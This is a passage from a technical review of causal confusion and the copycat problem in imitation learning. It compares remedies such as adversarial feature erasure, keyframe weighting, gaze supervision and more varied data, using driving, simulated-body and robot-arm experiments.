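Lee later withheld the last command and the velocity from a policy. This policy had an easier task than a pure clone because it also trained on three rounds of DAgger data. It mostly stopped copying the last command, and replacing the image or the goal now changed its output by more than 0.4 m/s. But its error on expert recordings rose to 0.31 m/s, and it completed 24 of 180 missions, compared with 38 for the policy from the first DAgger round. A drone needs velocity information to control its flight. Some information about the last command still reached the policy through another network, which forecast what the camera would show next.

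Another policy was trained on the same data with dropout, which hid both inputs in half of the training frames. Replacing the last command still changed the policy's output by 0.83 m/s, and the policy completed 28 of 180 missions.

### Erasing the previous action from the network

Wen and colleagues give the policy its observation history but train it to discard information about the previous action. An encoder turns the history into features $e_t$, a decoder $F$ predicts the expert's next action from those features, and an adversary $D$ is trained to predict the previous action. They train the encoder to improve the decoder's predictions and worsen the adversary's.

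If the adversary received only the features, the encoder would have to hide the correct next action to avoid the penalty. Suppose an expert repeats the previous action 99% of the time. Even if the features contained only the correct next action, the adversary could use them to guess the previous action with 99% accuracy.

The solution is to show the adversary the expert's current action $a_t$ as well. It can then make that 99% guess by itself, and the encoder pays only for what its features reveal beyond it. The full objective is

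$$\min_{E,F}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),\,a_t)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(\mu_t,\,a_t),\,a_{t-1}\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cloning loss. The middle term is an information bottleneck. The encoder $E$ outputs a distribution over features with mean $\mu_t$, and the penalty pushes this distribution towards random noise, so the features keep only the most useful information. In the last term, $D$ is trained to reduce its own error $\mathcal{L}$, while $E$ is trained to increase it.

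When consecutive actions are strongly correlated, the previous action contains very little information beyond the current one, which weakens the penalty for copying. A larger $\alpha$ can compensate, but someone has to choose its value.

The table shows average rewards on the six simulated bodies described earlier:

| Task | Plain clone with history | History dropout | Bottleneck alone | Adversary without current action, plus bottleneck | Full method | Expert |
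|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 830 | 2,030 | 1,629 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 223 | 473 | 322 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 577 | 638 | 607 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −80 | −70 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 283 | 962 | 1,310 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 406 | 1,260 | 795 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

Giving the adversary the current action made a large difference in Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah, but not in Reacher or Walker2d. In HalfCheetah, the bottleneck alone did as well as the full method, so limiting how much information the network retains can be enough. History dropout did worse than plain cloning in five of the six tasks. In Humanoid, every method remained far below the expert, which suggests that copying accounted for only a small part of the clone's poor performance.

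Wen and colleagues tested in Hopper whether the policy's features still contained information about the previous action. They trained a new network to predict that action from the current action and the features. Its error, in thousandths, was 0.38 with a plain clone's features and 5.97 with features from the version that used the adversary and no bottleneck. The second figure was no better than the 5.00 the network achieved from the current action alone. The adversary version's error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times the plain clone's, yet it earned a reward of 683, compared with the clone's 293.

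### Giving more weight to changes

A copycat is wrong only when the expert changes what it is doing. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* describes a method that makes those moments count for more. The researchers first train a small network $\psi$ to predict the expert's action from past actions alone, and measure its error on every recorded frame:

$$e_t = \big(\psi(a_{t-1},\,a_{t-2},\,\dots) - a_t\big)^2$$

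They then train the real policy on its full observation history, giving more weight to frames where this error is high. In one version, the frames with the largest errors get a fixed weight $W$ and the rest get a weight of 1. These keyframes affect only training, unlike the images that BPP keeps in a robot's memory. The weights took less than 15 minutes to calculate, even for the largest task.

The brake-light recording shows how much weight the method needs. The driver starts braking on one step when the light is still off, and the detector has a 95% chance of reporting the pedestrian on that step. On the other 79 steps with the light off, it raises an average of 3.95 false alarms. Braking becomes the best prediction when

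$$0.95\,W > 3.95$$

so any weight above about 4.2 is enough. This has the same effect as ALICE's reweighting but needs no simulator, because it assumes that the situations that deserve more weight are the moments when the expert's action changes.

The method fails if the better policy also makes its mistakes at those moments. In the earlier 1,000-frame example, the policy that watched the road was wrong on all ten frames where the driver's action changed and on the ten frames after them, while the policy that followed the light was wrong only on the first ten. Extra weight on the frames where the action changed adds the same amount to both errors, so the light-following policy has the lower error at any weight. The method also gives the same extra weight to a change of action whether the driver is responding to a green light or their hand has slipped.

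Lee tried a similar weighting on the drone, again with DAgger data. Frames in which the expert's action differed most from the last command received up to ten times the normal weight. The policy still followed its last command closely and completed 28 of 180 missions.

### Predicting speed from the image

Codevilla and colleagues change the loss in a different way, by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image. To predict speed well, the visual part of the network has to detect what makes drivers go fast or slow, such as an open road or a red light. These features are also useful for driving.

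Predicting speed as an extra task gives the policy an alternative to the shortcut, but it doesn't discourage the policy from using the speed reading it also receives, and the inertia problem remained.

### Remembering only what predicts a change

Chuang and colleagues change the network's structure so that the policy can't easily recover its previous action from the history. A memory module receives past and present images and learns to predict the change in the expert's action, $a_t - a_{t-1}$. The policy receives only the current image and the memory's features $m_t$, and predicts the action itself. Training the policy doesn't change the memory module, so it can't cause $m_t$ to encode the previous action.

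The prediction target comes from a formula for what the memory adds once the previous action is known:

$$I(m_t;\,a_t \mid a_{t-1}) \;\ge\; H(a_t - a_{t-1} \mid a_{t-1}) \;-\; H(a_t - a_{t-1} \mid m_t)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the expert. Training the memory to predict the change reduces the second term, which raises the lower limit on the left side.

Always predicting "no change" would have the same low error as copying, so a memory trained this way might learn very little. The policy would then lose the benefit of its history, but it would also have nothing to copy. A more serious weakness is that the previous action still helps predict the change, because a driver who is already braking as hard as possible can't brake any harder. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't guarantee the removal of all information about the previous action.

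They compared the method with most of the others in CARLA. Every policy learned from 100 hours of driving and received no speed reading. All but the first also received six past images. The table gives the average number of successful drives in dense traffic:

| Method | Training town and weather | New weather | New town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Plain history | 34.1 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
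| History dropout | 35.6 | 16.7 | 11.3 |
| Adversary | 31.2 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Keyframe weighting | 41.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Predicting the change | 52.0 | 19.0 | 25.7 |
| DAgger, 150,000 expert labels | 42.7 | 14.7 | 12.0 |

Predicting the change did best in every column, even against DAgger, which received a great deal of extra help. Adversarial training had worked well on joint positions, but here it did slightly worse than plain history in two of the three conditions. It also lowered rewards when simulated bodies learned from images, for example from 615 to 270 in HalfCheetah. Wen and colleagues had themselves found no significant improvement with images. Chuang and colleagues think adversarial training can't handle such large inputs.

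A direct test of copying replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The test used moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going. With the images replaced, the plain-history policy chose to stop in 40.9% of cases, compared with 23.0% for keyframe weighting and 16.2% for predicting the change.

Another of their experiments complicates the explanation. They trained the memory to predict the previous action, which is the information it was supposed to leave out. This version still completed 47.0 drives in the training town, compared with 52.0 for the proper method and 34.1 for plain history. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from separating the memory from the policy, and less from what the memory predicts. When the policy's training signal could alter the memory, the number of completed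 drives fell from 52.0 to 45.0.

### Offering an easier hint

In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) keep the history and add a more attractive shortcut, an approach they call priming. A small network first makes a rough prediction of the action from the latest frame alone. The main network then receives this prediction along with the full history.

Their argument relies on a tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions of their inputs first. If one input is already close to the right answer, using it is the simplest option. They demonstrated this with a small network that had to learn the curve $1.5x^5 + 2x$ from noisy points between 0 and 1. In that range, the curve $1.5x^4 + 2x$ is almost identical, but the two separate quickly beyond 1. The researchers gave the network an extra input and tested it between 1 and 2:

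| Extra input | Error against the true curve | Error against the other curve |
|---|---|---|
| None (always 0) | 18.13 | 8.84 |
| $x^5$ | 0.24 | 9.08 |
| $x^4$ | 9.06 | 0.26 |

The hint determined which curve the network learned. With the wrong hint, it learned the wrong curve almost perfectly, even though all its training data came from the correct one. All three versions fitted the range between 0 and 1 about equally well, so the error there did not show which curve the network had learned.

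The latest frame is a reasonable hint for a driver because it shows a green light without revealing the previous action. But it can also be a poor hint, since policies given only the current image completed very few drives in Chuang and colleagues' tests. Wen, Qian and colleagues report that priming outperformed several other methods in CARLA and MuJoCo. However, the design doesn't prevent the main network from copying, and their theorem covers only a simplified network at a certain point in its training.

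### Hiding whole objects and following the expert's eyes

Some nuisances, like a dashboard light or a score display, have their own place in the image. OREO, the method proposed in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, hides entire objects at random during training. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) describes OREO as using a network that represents each image with a limited set of codes, then masking all the regions that share a code. This can hide a printed digit completely, while masking random pixels would leave it readable. Nobody has to identify the misleading object, but it must have its own codes. As with any form of dropout, nothing is hidden when the trained policy acts.

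GABRIL uses an eye tracker to find out what the expert considered important. The researchers turn the recorded gaze into a map $g$, with a bright spot wherever the person looked around that moment. The map includes the next few frames, because people often look at an object just before it matters. Training then adds a penalty when the network's strongest image features are somewhere else:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cloning}} + \lambda\,\big\|\,\phi(\psi(o)) - g\,\big\|^2$$

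Here $\psi(o)$ stands for the image features, and $\phi$ turns them into a map of where they are strongest. The finished policy doesn't need gaze data.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded people playing 15 Atari games for a total of 1,160 minutes. They trained policies on the ordinary screen and on a version that also showed the previous action. They also tested an older gaze method from *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning* (2019), which varies the dropout rate across the image according to where the person is looking. In its original driving tests, that method let a car travel 55.2% further before an infraction than uniform dropout did. The table gives each method's average improvement over plain cloning on the same kind of screen:

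| Method | Ordinary screen | Previous action shown |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO and GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout and GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% |

GABRIL helped most when the misleading label was on the screen, as expected if players ignored the label. Showing the previous action lowered the plain clone's score in all 15 games, but GABRIL brought the score back to the plain clone's ordinary level in only four.

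In CARLA, the researchers chose ten kinds of driving task that seemed likely to cause causal confusion and recorded 71 minutes of driving. GABRIL improved on cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. Collecting gaze data takes special equipment, but GABRIL still worked reasonably well in two Atari games when only 20% of the recordings included gaze data.

The method assumes that the expert's gaze doesn't respond to the nuisance. This is plausible for a brake light on the dashboard but less so for the speedometer, which drivers check. Gaze data also shows where the expert looks, but not what the model should learn from that region. For example, when a driver watches the car in front, the change in its apparent size over several frames also reveals the driver's own recent braking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem.

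### What each method must know in advance

The methods need different kinds of knowledge about the nuisance, and each would miss some shortcuts:

| Method | What its designers must know | A shortcut it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding or dropout | Which inputs mislead | The same information in another input |
| Adversary | The nuisance and its value at every step | One that nobody has named |
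| Keyframe weighting | That the policy copies, and that changes in action mark the important moments | One that also predicts the changes |
| Speed prediction | That speed is the misleading input | Past images |
| Predicting the change | That the history reveals the previous action, and that the current image is safe | A dashboard light in the current image |
| Priming | Which part of the input is most trustworthy | One inside that part |
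| OREO | That the nuisance is a separate object | The car's own movement between frames |
| GABRIL | Where the expert looked | Anything misleading that the expert looks at |

The adversarial method requires the most specific knowledge of the nuisance. GABRIL requires none, though it does require extra recordings. For the ordinary copycat problem, this knowledge is easy to supply because the nuisance is the previous action, which is already in the data. It is much harder to supply for a robot arm that may have learned to rely on a background object nobody noticed.

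Designers must also choose how strongly to apply each method, and held-out error is a poor guide. In PlanTF, a dropout rate of 50% gave a better open-loop score than 75% (89.12 against 87.07) but a worse closed-loop score (83.71 against 86.48). Someone choosing from recordings alone would have picked the lower rate, and would have rejected Wen and colleagues' adversary in Hopper because its error was ten times as high. So even when training needs only demonstrations, choosing good settings usually requires some rollouts.

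## Do larger and more varied datasets cure the problem?

A larger dataset cures causal confusion only if the new recordings break the correlation between the misleading signal and the expert's action, which more recordings of the same kind usually don't do. Recordings that deliberately vary the misleading signal have worked in small controlled tests. The strongest claim for data is that large, varied training sets let a robot use memory without any special remedy. No experiment has isolated the effect of variety, so this claim rests on a proposed explanation for a good result.

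### Repetition, variety and recovery

"More data" can mean more demonstrations of the same kind, more varied demonstrations, or recordings in which something goes wrong and the expert corrects it. Each affects different nuisance variables.

Suppose a robot arm learns to pick up either a tissue bag or a snack bag, and sees the table through either a left or a right camera. In the original demonstrations, the tissue bag always goes with the left camera and the snack bag with the right. The table shows how many demonstrations each dataset has, and how often someone who knew only the camera could guess the task:

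| Dataset | Left camera: tissue / snack | Right camera: tissue / snack | Correct guesses from the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 / 0 | 0 / 20 | 100% |
| Five times as many | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 100% |
| Original plus recoveries from missed grasps | 40 / 0 | 0 / 40 | 100% |
| Both tasks from both cameras | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 50% |

Only the last dataset makes the camera useless as a predictor, and it is no larger than the original.

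Recoveries matter more for the copycat problem. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, recorded at ten frames a second, and the driver presses the throttle in the last frame, when the light turns green. If the policy mistakes red for green in 1% of frames, about four of the stationary frames will look green, but three of those will really be red. The driver accelerates in only one of the four, so the best prediction is that the car stays put. Ten times as many ordinary stops wouldn't change that proportion, and neither would recordings from more towns, if drivers everywhere wait for green.

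Now suppose someone also stops the car at green lights for no reason and records the driver setting off again. Each of these stops adds a frame in which the car is stationary, the light looks green and the driver accelerates. If there are three of these stops for every ordinary one, the driver accelerates in about 57% of the frames where the light looks green, and the best prediction becomes "go".

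Spencer and colleagues' guarantee for unlimited data holds only if the recordings cover every relevant situation, because an expert who never makes an unwanted stop can't demonstrate how to end one.

### Ten times as much of the same driving

In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues tested the effect of adding more data with little added variety. All their training data came from one simulated town, four kinds of weather and one scripted driver. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of it, four times for each amount. Ten hours gave the best results in most conditions, and failures from inertia became more common as the data grew.

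The harm was very uneven. These are the results for the empty town task, in percent:

| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3 | 96.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Training town, new weather | 98.7 | 98.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| New town, training weather | 66.0 | 72.3 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| New town and new weather | 90.7 | 55.3 | 4.0 | 42.0 |

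The extra 90 hours of data made almost no difference in the training town and helped slightly in the new town under familiar weather. When both town and weather were new, success fell sharply, and timeouts accounted for all of the loss. The results at traffic lights were similarly mixed. Increasing the data from 10 to 100 hours reduced the share of lights the car crossed on red from 47% to 27% in the training conditions, but raised it from 64% to 78% when town and weather were both new.

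Codevilla and colleagues explain that most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, so extra hours mainly add more of the same. The earlier brake-light arithmetic partly supports this. Ten times as much driving contains ten times as many steps and occasions to brake, so the error rate at which copying beats watching the road stays the same. The arithmetic explains why more of the same driving wouldn't cure the shortcut, but not why it would make driving worse. For that, the researchers point to overfitting to a single town with little visual variety.

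Their recordings did include recoveries from steering errors. During part of the data collection, they pushed the steering off course, then kept the driver's corrections for training and discarded the drift. A model can learn from those corrections how to return to the middle of the lane, but not how to start moving again after an unwanted stop.

The result also depended on pretraining. The main policies started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without pretraining, success rates were highest with 100 hours of data, but still lower than the pretrained policies achieved with less. Inertia failures increased with more data in both cases. This is good evidence that more repetitive data did not remove the inertia problem, but weaker evidence that it makes driving worse overall. De Haan and colleagues' dataset-size curves fit the first conclusion,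 since some of their confounded clones never caught up with the unconfounded ones.

### Thousands of hours of real driving

Newer studies use far more data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on 16 to 8,192 hours of real driving from more than ten countries. The policies received camera images, a navigation command and the car's current speed and acceleration. The researchers left out past observations because these predict the next movement too well.

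The open-loop error kept falling. For the endpoint of a three-second path, the researchers fitted the curve

$$y = 0.543 + 1.358\,x^{-0.396}$$

where $x$ is the number of hours and $y$ is the error as a fraction of its value at 16 hours. At 8,192 hours the formula gives 0.58, and 0.543 of that is a constant that more of the same data would not remove. Naumann and colleagues estimate that lowering the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and lowering it by 5% about 273,000. The constant belongs to this particular network, however. A policy with a larger image network reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours.

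In closed-loop testing, the improvement stopped much sooner. The test used two simulated highway scenarios with little traffic and measured how far the car drove before leaving the road. The distance grew with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre. Neither a larger planning network nor altered training images increased this distance.

Naumann and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to covariate shift, and suggest adding recordings in which the car returns to its lane from a near-failure. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it. The policies were also trained on real images but drove in simulated ones, which could have limited their performance too. Drifting out of a lane is not a typical copycat failure, so the plateau is poor evidence about whether the policies relied too much on the car's speed.

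*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a study from Waymo, had a more encouraging result. It used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Instead of camera images, the models received the past five seconds of road users' positions and movements. This included the car's own motion, so its previous action was easy to recover. In 30-second closed-loop simulations, failures fell steadily as the researchers used more computation for training. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver.

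The study can't show how much of this improvement came from data, because the researchers enlarged the models and the datasets together. According to their fitted exponents, a hundredfold increase in computation calls for a model about 18 times as large and about 7.6 times as many training examples. The tested policies also relied on more than imitation. At each step, the model proposed 128 paths, and a formula that included a bonus for progress along the route chose one. The researchers tuned that bonus for each model in closed-loop simulation until all the models were about equally assertive. This tuning makes the comparison between models fairer, but it would also correct much of any tendency to stop too often.

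Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, whereas Naumann and colleagues conclude that gains in one do not translate directly into gains in the other. The two studies differ so much in their inputs, models and tests that both conclusions could be right for the systems studied. Neither study altered the ego state or the history to test what the policies were responding to.

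The choice of recordings may matter more than their number. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which adding rare scenarios to the training data worked better than adding randomly chosen ones.

### How pooled datasets create shortcuts

Robot arms also benefit more from variety than from repetition. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), policies did better in new environments with new objects as the number of training environments and objects grew. Extra demonstrations in each environment soon stopped helping, and policies trained on a quarter of the demonstrations did about as well as those trained on all of them. The researchers varied the number of settings and the number of demonstrations separately, so the comparison is controlled. But it measures how well policies generalize, not which cues they use.

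Variety can also create shortcuts if the varied features always appear in the same combinations. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found this pattern in Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of robot datasets with more than a million recordings. Separate groups collected the datasets with their own robots, rooms, cameras and tasks, so the background reveals a recording's dataset, which narrows down the task. Of the 182,158 tasks in the part of the pool they examined, only 165 appeared in more than one dataset. When they told three policies trained on the pool to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset, all three picked up a Coke can, a task from another.

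Xing and colleagues call this fragmentation and measure the resulting correlation with a normalized form of mutual information. Let $u$ be the task and $v$ the camera position. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no camera positions,

$$\frac{2\,I(u;v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropy, in bits, of the tasks and camera positions inside each dataset. With one task and one camera position in each dataset, $C$ is zero and the correlation is 1, its maximum. With five equally common tasks in each, $C$ is about 4.64 and the correlation falls to 0.46.

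In both cases, the camera provides exactly one bit of information: which dataset the recording belongs to. But identifying one task out of ten takes 3.32 bits, so a policy that relies on the camera still has to get the other 2.32 bits from the instruction or the objects.

The same arithmetic explains a case where more variety did harm. Xing and colleagues trained MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on ten simulated tasks. When they increased the number of camera viewpoints from two to ten by giving each task its own, success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, because each viewpoint now completely identified its task.

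To test whether the right kind of variety helps, the researchers also built pairs of simulated datasets in which one range of viewpoints went with one set of object positions, then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. At first, all the policies failed every swapped trial. MiniVLA, π0 and a diffusion policy succeeded in some trials when the range of viewpoints within each dataset was wider or the two ranges were closer together. Each task had 200 demonstrations throughout, so the gain in the viewpoint tests came from variety, not from more data. More object positions reduced reliance on the shortcut for the two models that received instructions, but not for the diffusion policy, which received none.

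### Connecting the pieces

The tissue bag and snack bag come from Xing and colleagues' test on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of each task, one from each camera, with both bags always on the table. They then requested each bag from the camera that had not recorded it. People also scored how far the robot followed the camera cue instead of the instruction, from 0 to 1:

| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
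|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.60 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

π0 had already trained on large robot datasets before this experiment. That pretraining did not protect it from a shortcut in 40 new demonstrations.

Adding the third object worked better, which is surprising because the original shortcut was still available. A policy could fit every demonstration by following the instruction for the third object and relying on the camera for the two bags. The robot apparently didn't learn this mixed rule, perhaps because following the instruction for all three objects was simpler once it had to do so for one. But the researchers did not compare the third object with an equal number of extra demonstrations of the two bags, so part of the gain could come from having more data.

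The artificial images give a cleaner comparison because they broke the link between camera and task without adding any new movements. An image-generating model made them by redrawing every recorded frame from the other camera's position. In another real test, swapping objects between scenes in the recorded images lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. The researchers have not tried either method on a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment.

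Xing and colleagues also credit careful control over data collection for the strength of newer models such as π0.5. This is an after-the-fact interpretation, and those models differ from older ones in many other ways. In the LIBERO tests, π0.5 still often reached for an object's old position after fine-tuning on demonstrations where the object never moved.

### Can enough data make memory safe?

A policy with memory needs data that covers different histories as well as different scenes. Mark and colleagues tested whether more demonstrations would help in their mug task. Their main comparison used only 200 of the 900 demonstrations that five operators had recorded, and the policy with plain history did far worse than the one with keyframes. Adding demonstrations at first made the plain-history policy worse, but with enough of them it caught up with the keyframe policy.

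Mark and colleagues suggest that the first additions brought in more varied behavior, which exposed more ways to fail. The later recovery fits their argument about coverage, because unusual histories accumulate slowly. In the earlier marshmallow example, a set of 900 demonstrations would contain about six, instead of one or two, with four or more attempts.

This is a direct test of dataset size, and it shows that plain history can work without a special remedy, but it covers only one task. The operators also used different strategies and worked at different speeds, so adding their demonstrations may have increased variety as well as quantity.

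Torne, Pertsch and colleagues took the short video memory from MEM, their policy for long household jobs, and added it to π0.6, a strong vision-language-action model that sees only the present. On dexterous tasks that need no memory, such as folding laundry and assembling a cardboard box, the model with memory did as well as the original. It had no extra training objective to discourage copying, even though its memory included past joint positions, which reveal the previous action.

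They attribute this largely to varied pretraining. The robot recordings differed in quality, speed and control rate, and the training set also included internet videos. The explanation is plausible because elapsed time becomes a worse guide to progress if some demonstrators work quickly and others slowly. But the pretraining data also contained recordings of policies acting on their own and of people correcting them. The policy may have learned from these how to respond to its own mistakes, which is a separate benefit from variety.

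The design of the memory could be another reason. The video encoder merges past frames into its description of the current frame and passes only that description to the rest of the network. This limits how much information about the past reaches the policy, and Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that such a limit can reduce copying by itself.

Torne, Pertsch and colleagues took the ordinary π0.6, which had already trained on the same varied robot data, and added the video memory only during the final training on the target tasks. This version was noticeably worse at using past information than the one that had memory from the start of pretraining.

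The experiment shows that a policy benefits from practising with memory during pretraining. Both versions had seen the same varied robot data and differed in how long they had trained with memory, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of variety. It also used tasks that require memory, whereas the claim about causal confusion concerns tasks where memory could only do harm.

It could also matter when variety is introduced. Zhang and An tried to cure the clock shortcut by adding pauses and failed, but they added them only during training on the target tasks. To test Torne, Pertsch and colleagues' explanation directly, researchers could pretrain two policies with the same memory on equally large datasets, one varied and one uniform, then run both on the dexterous tasks with and without interruptions.
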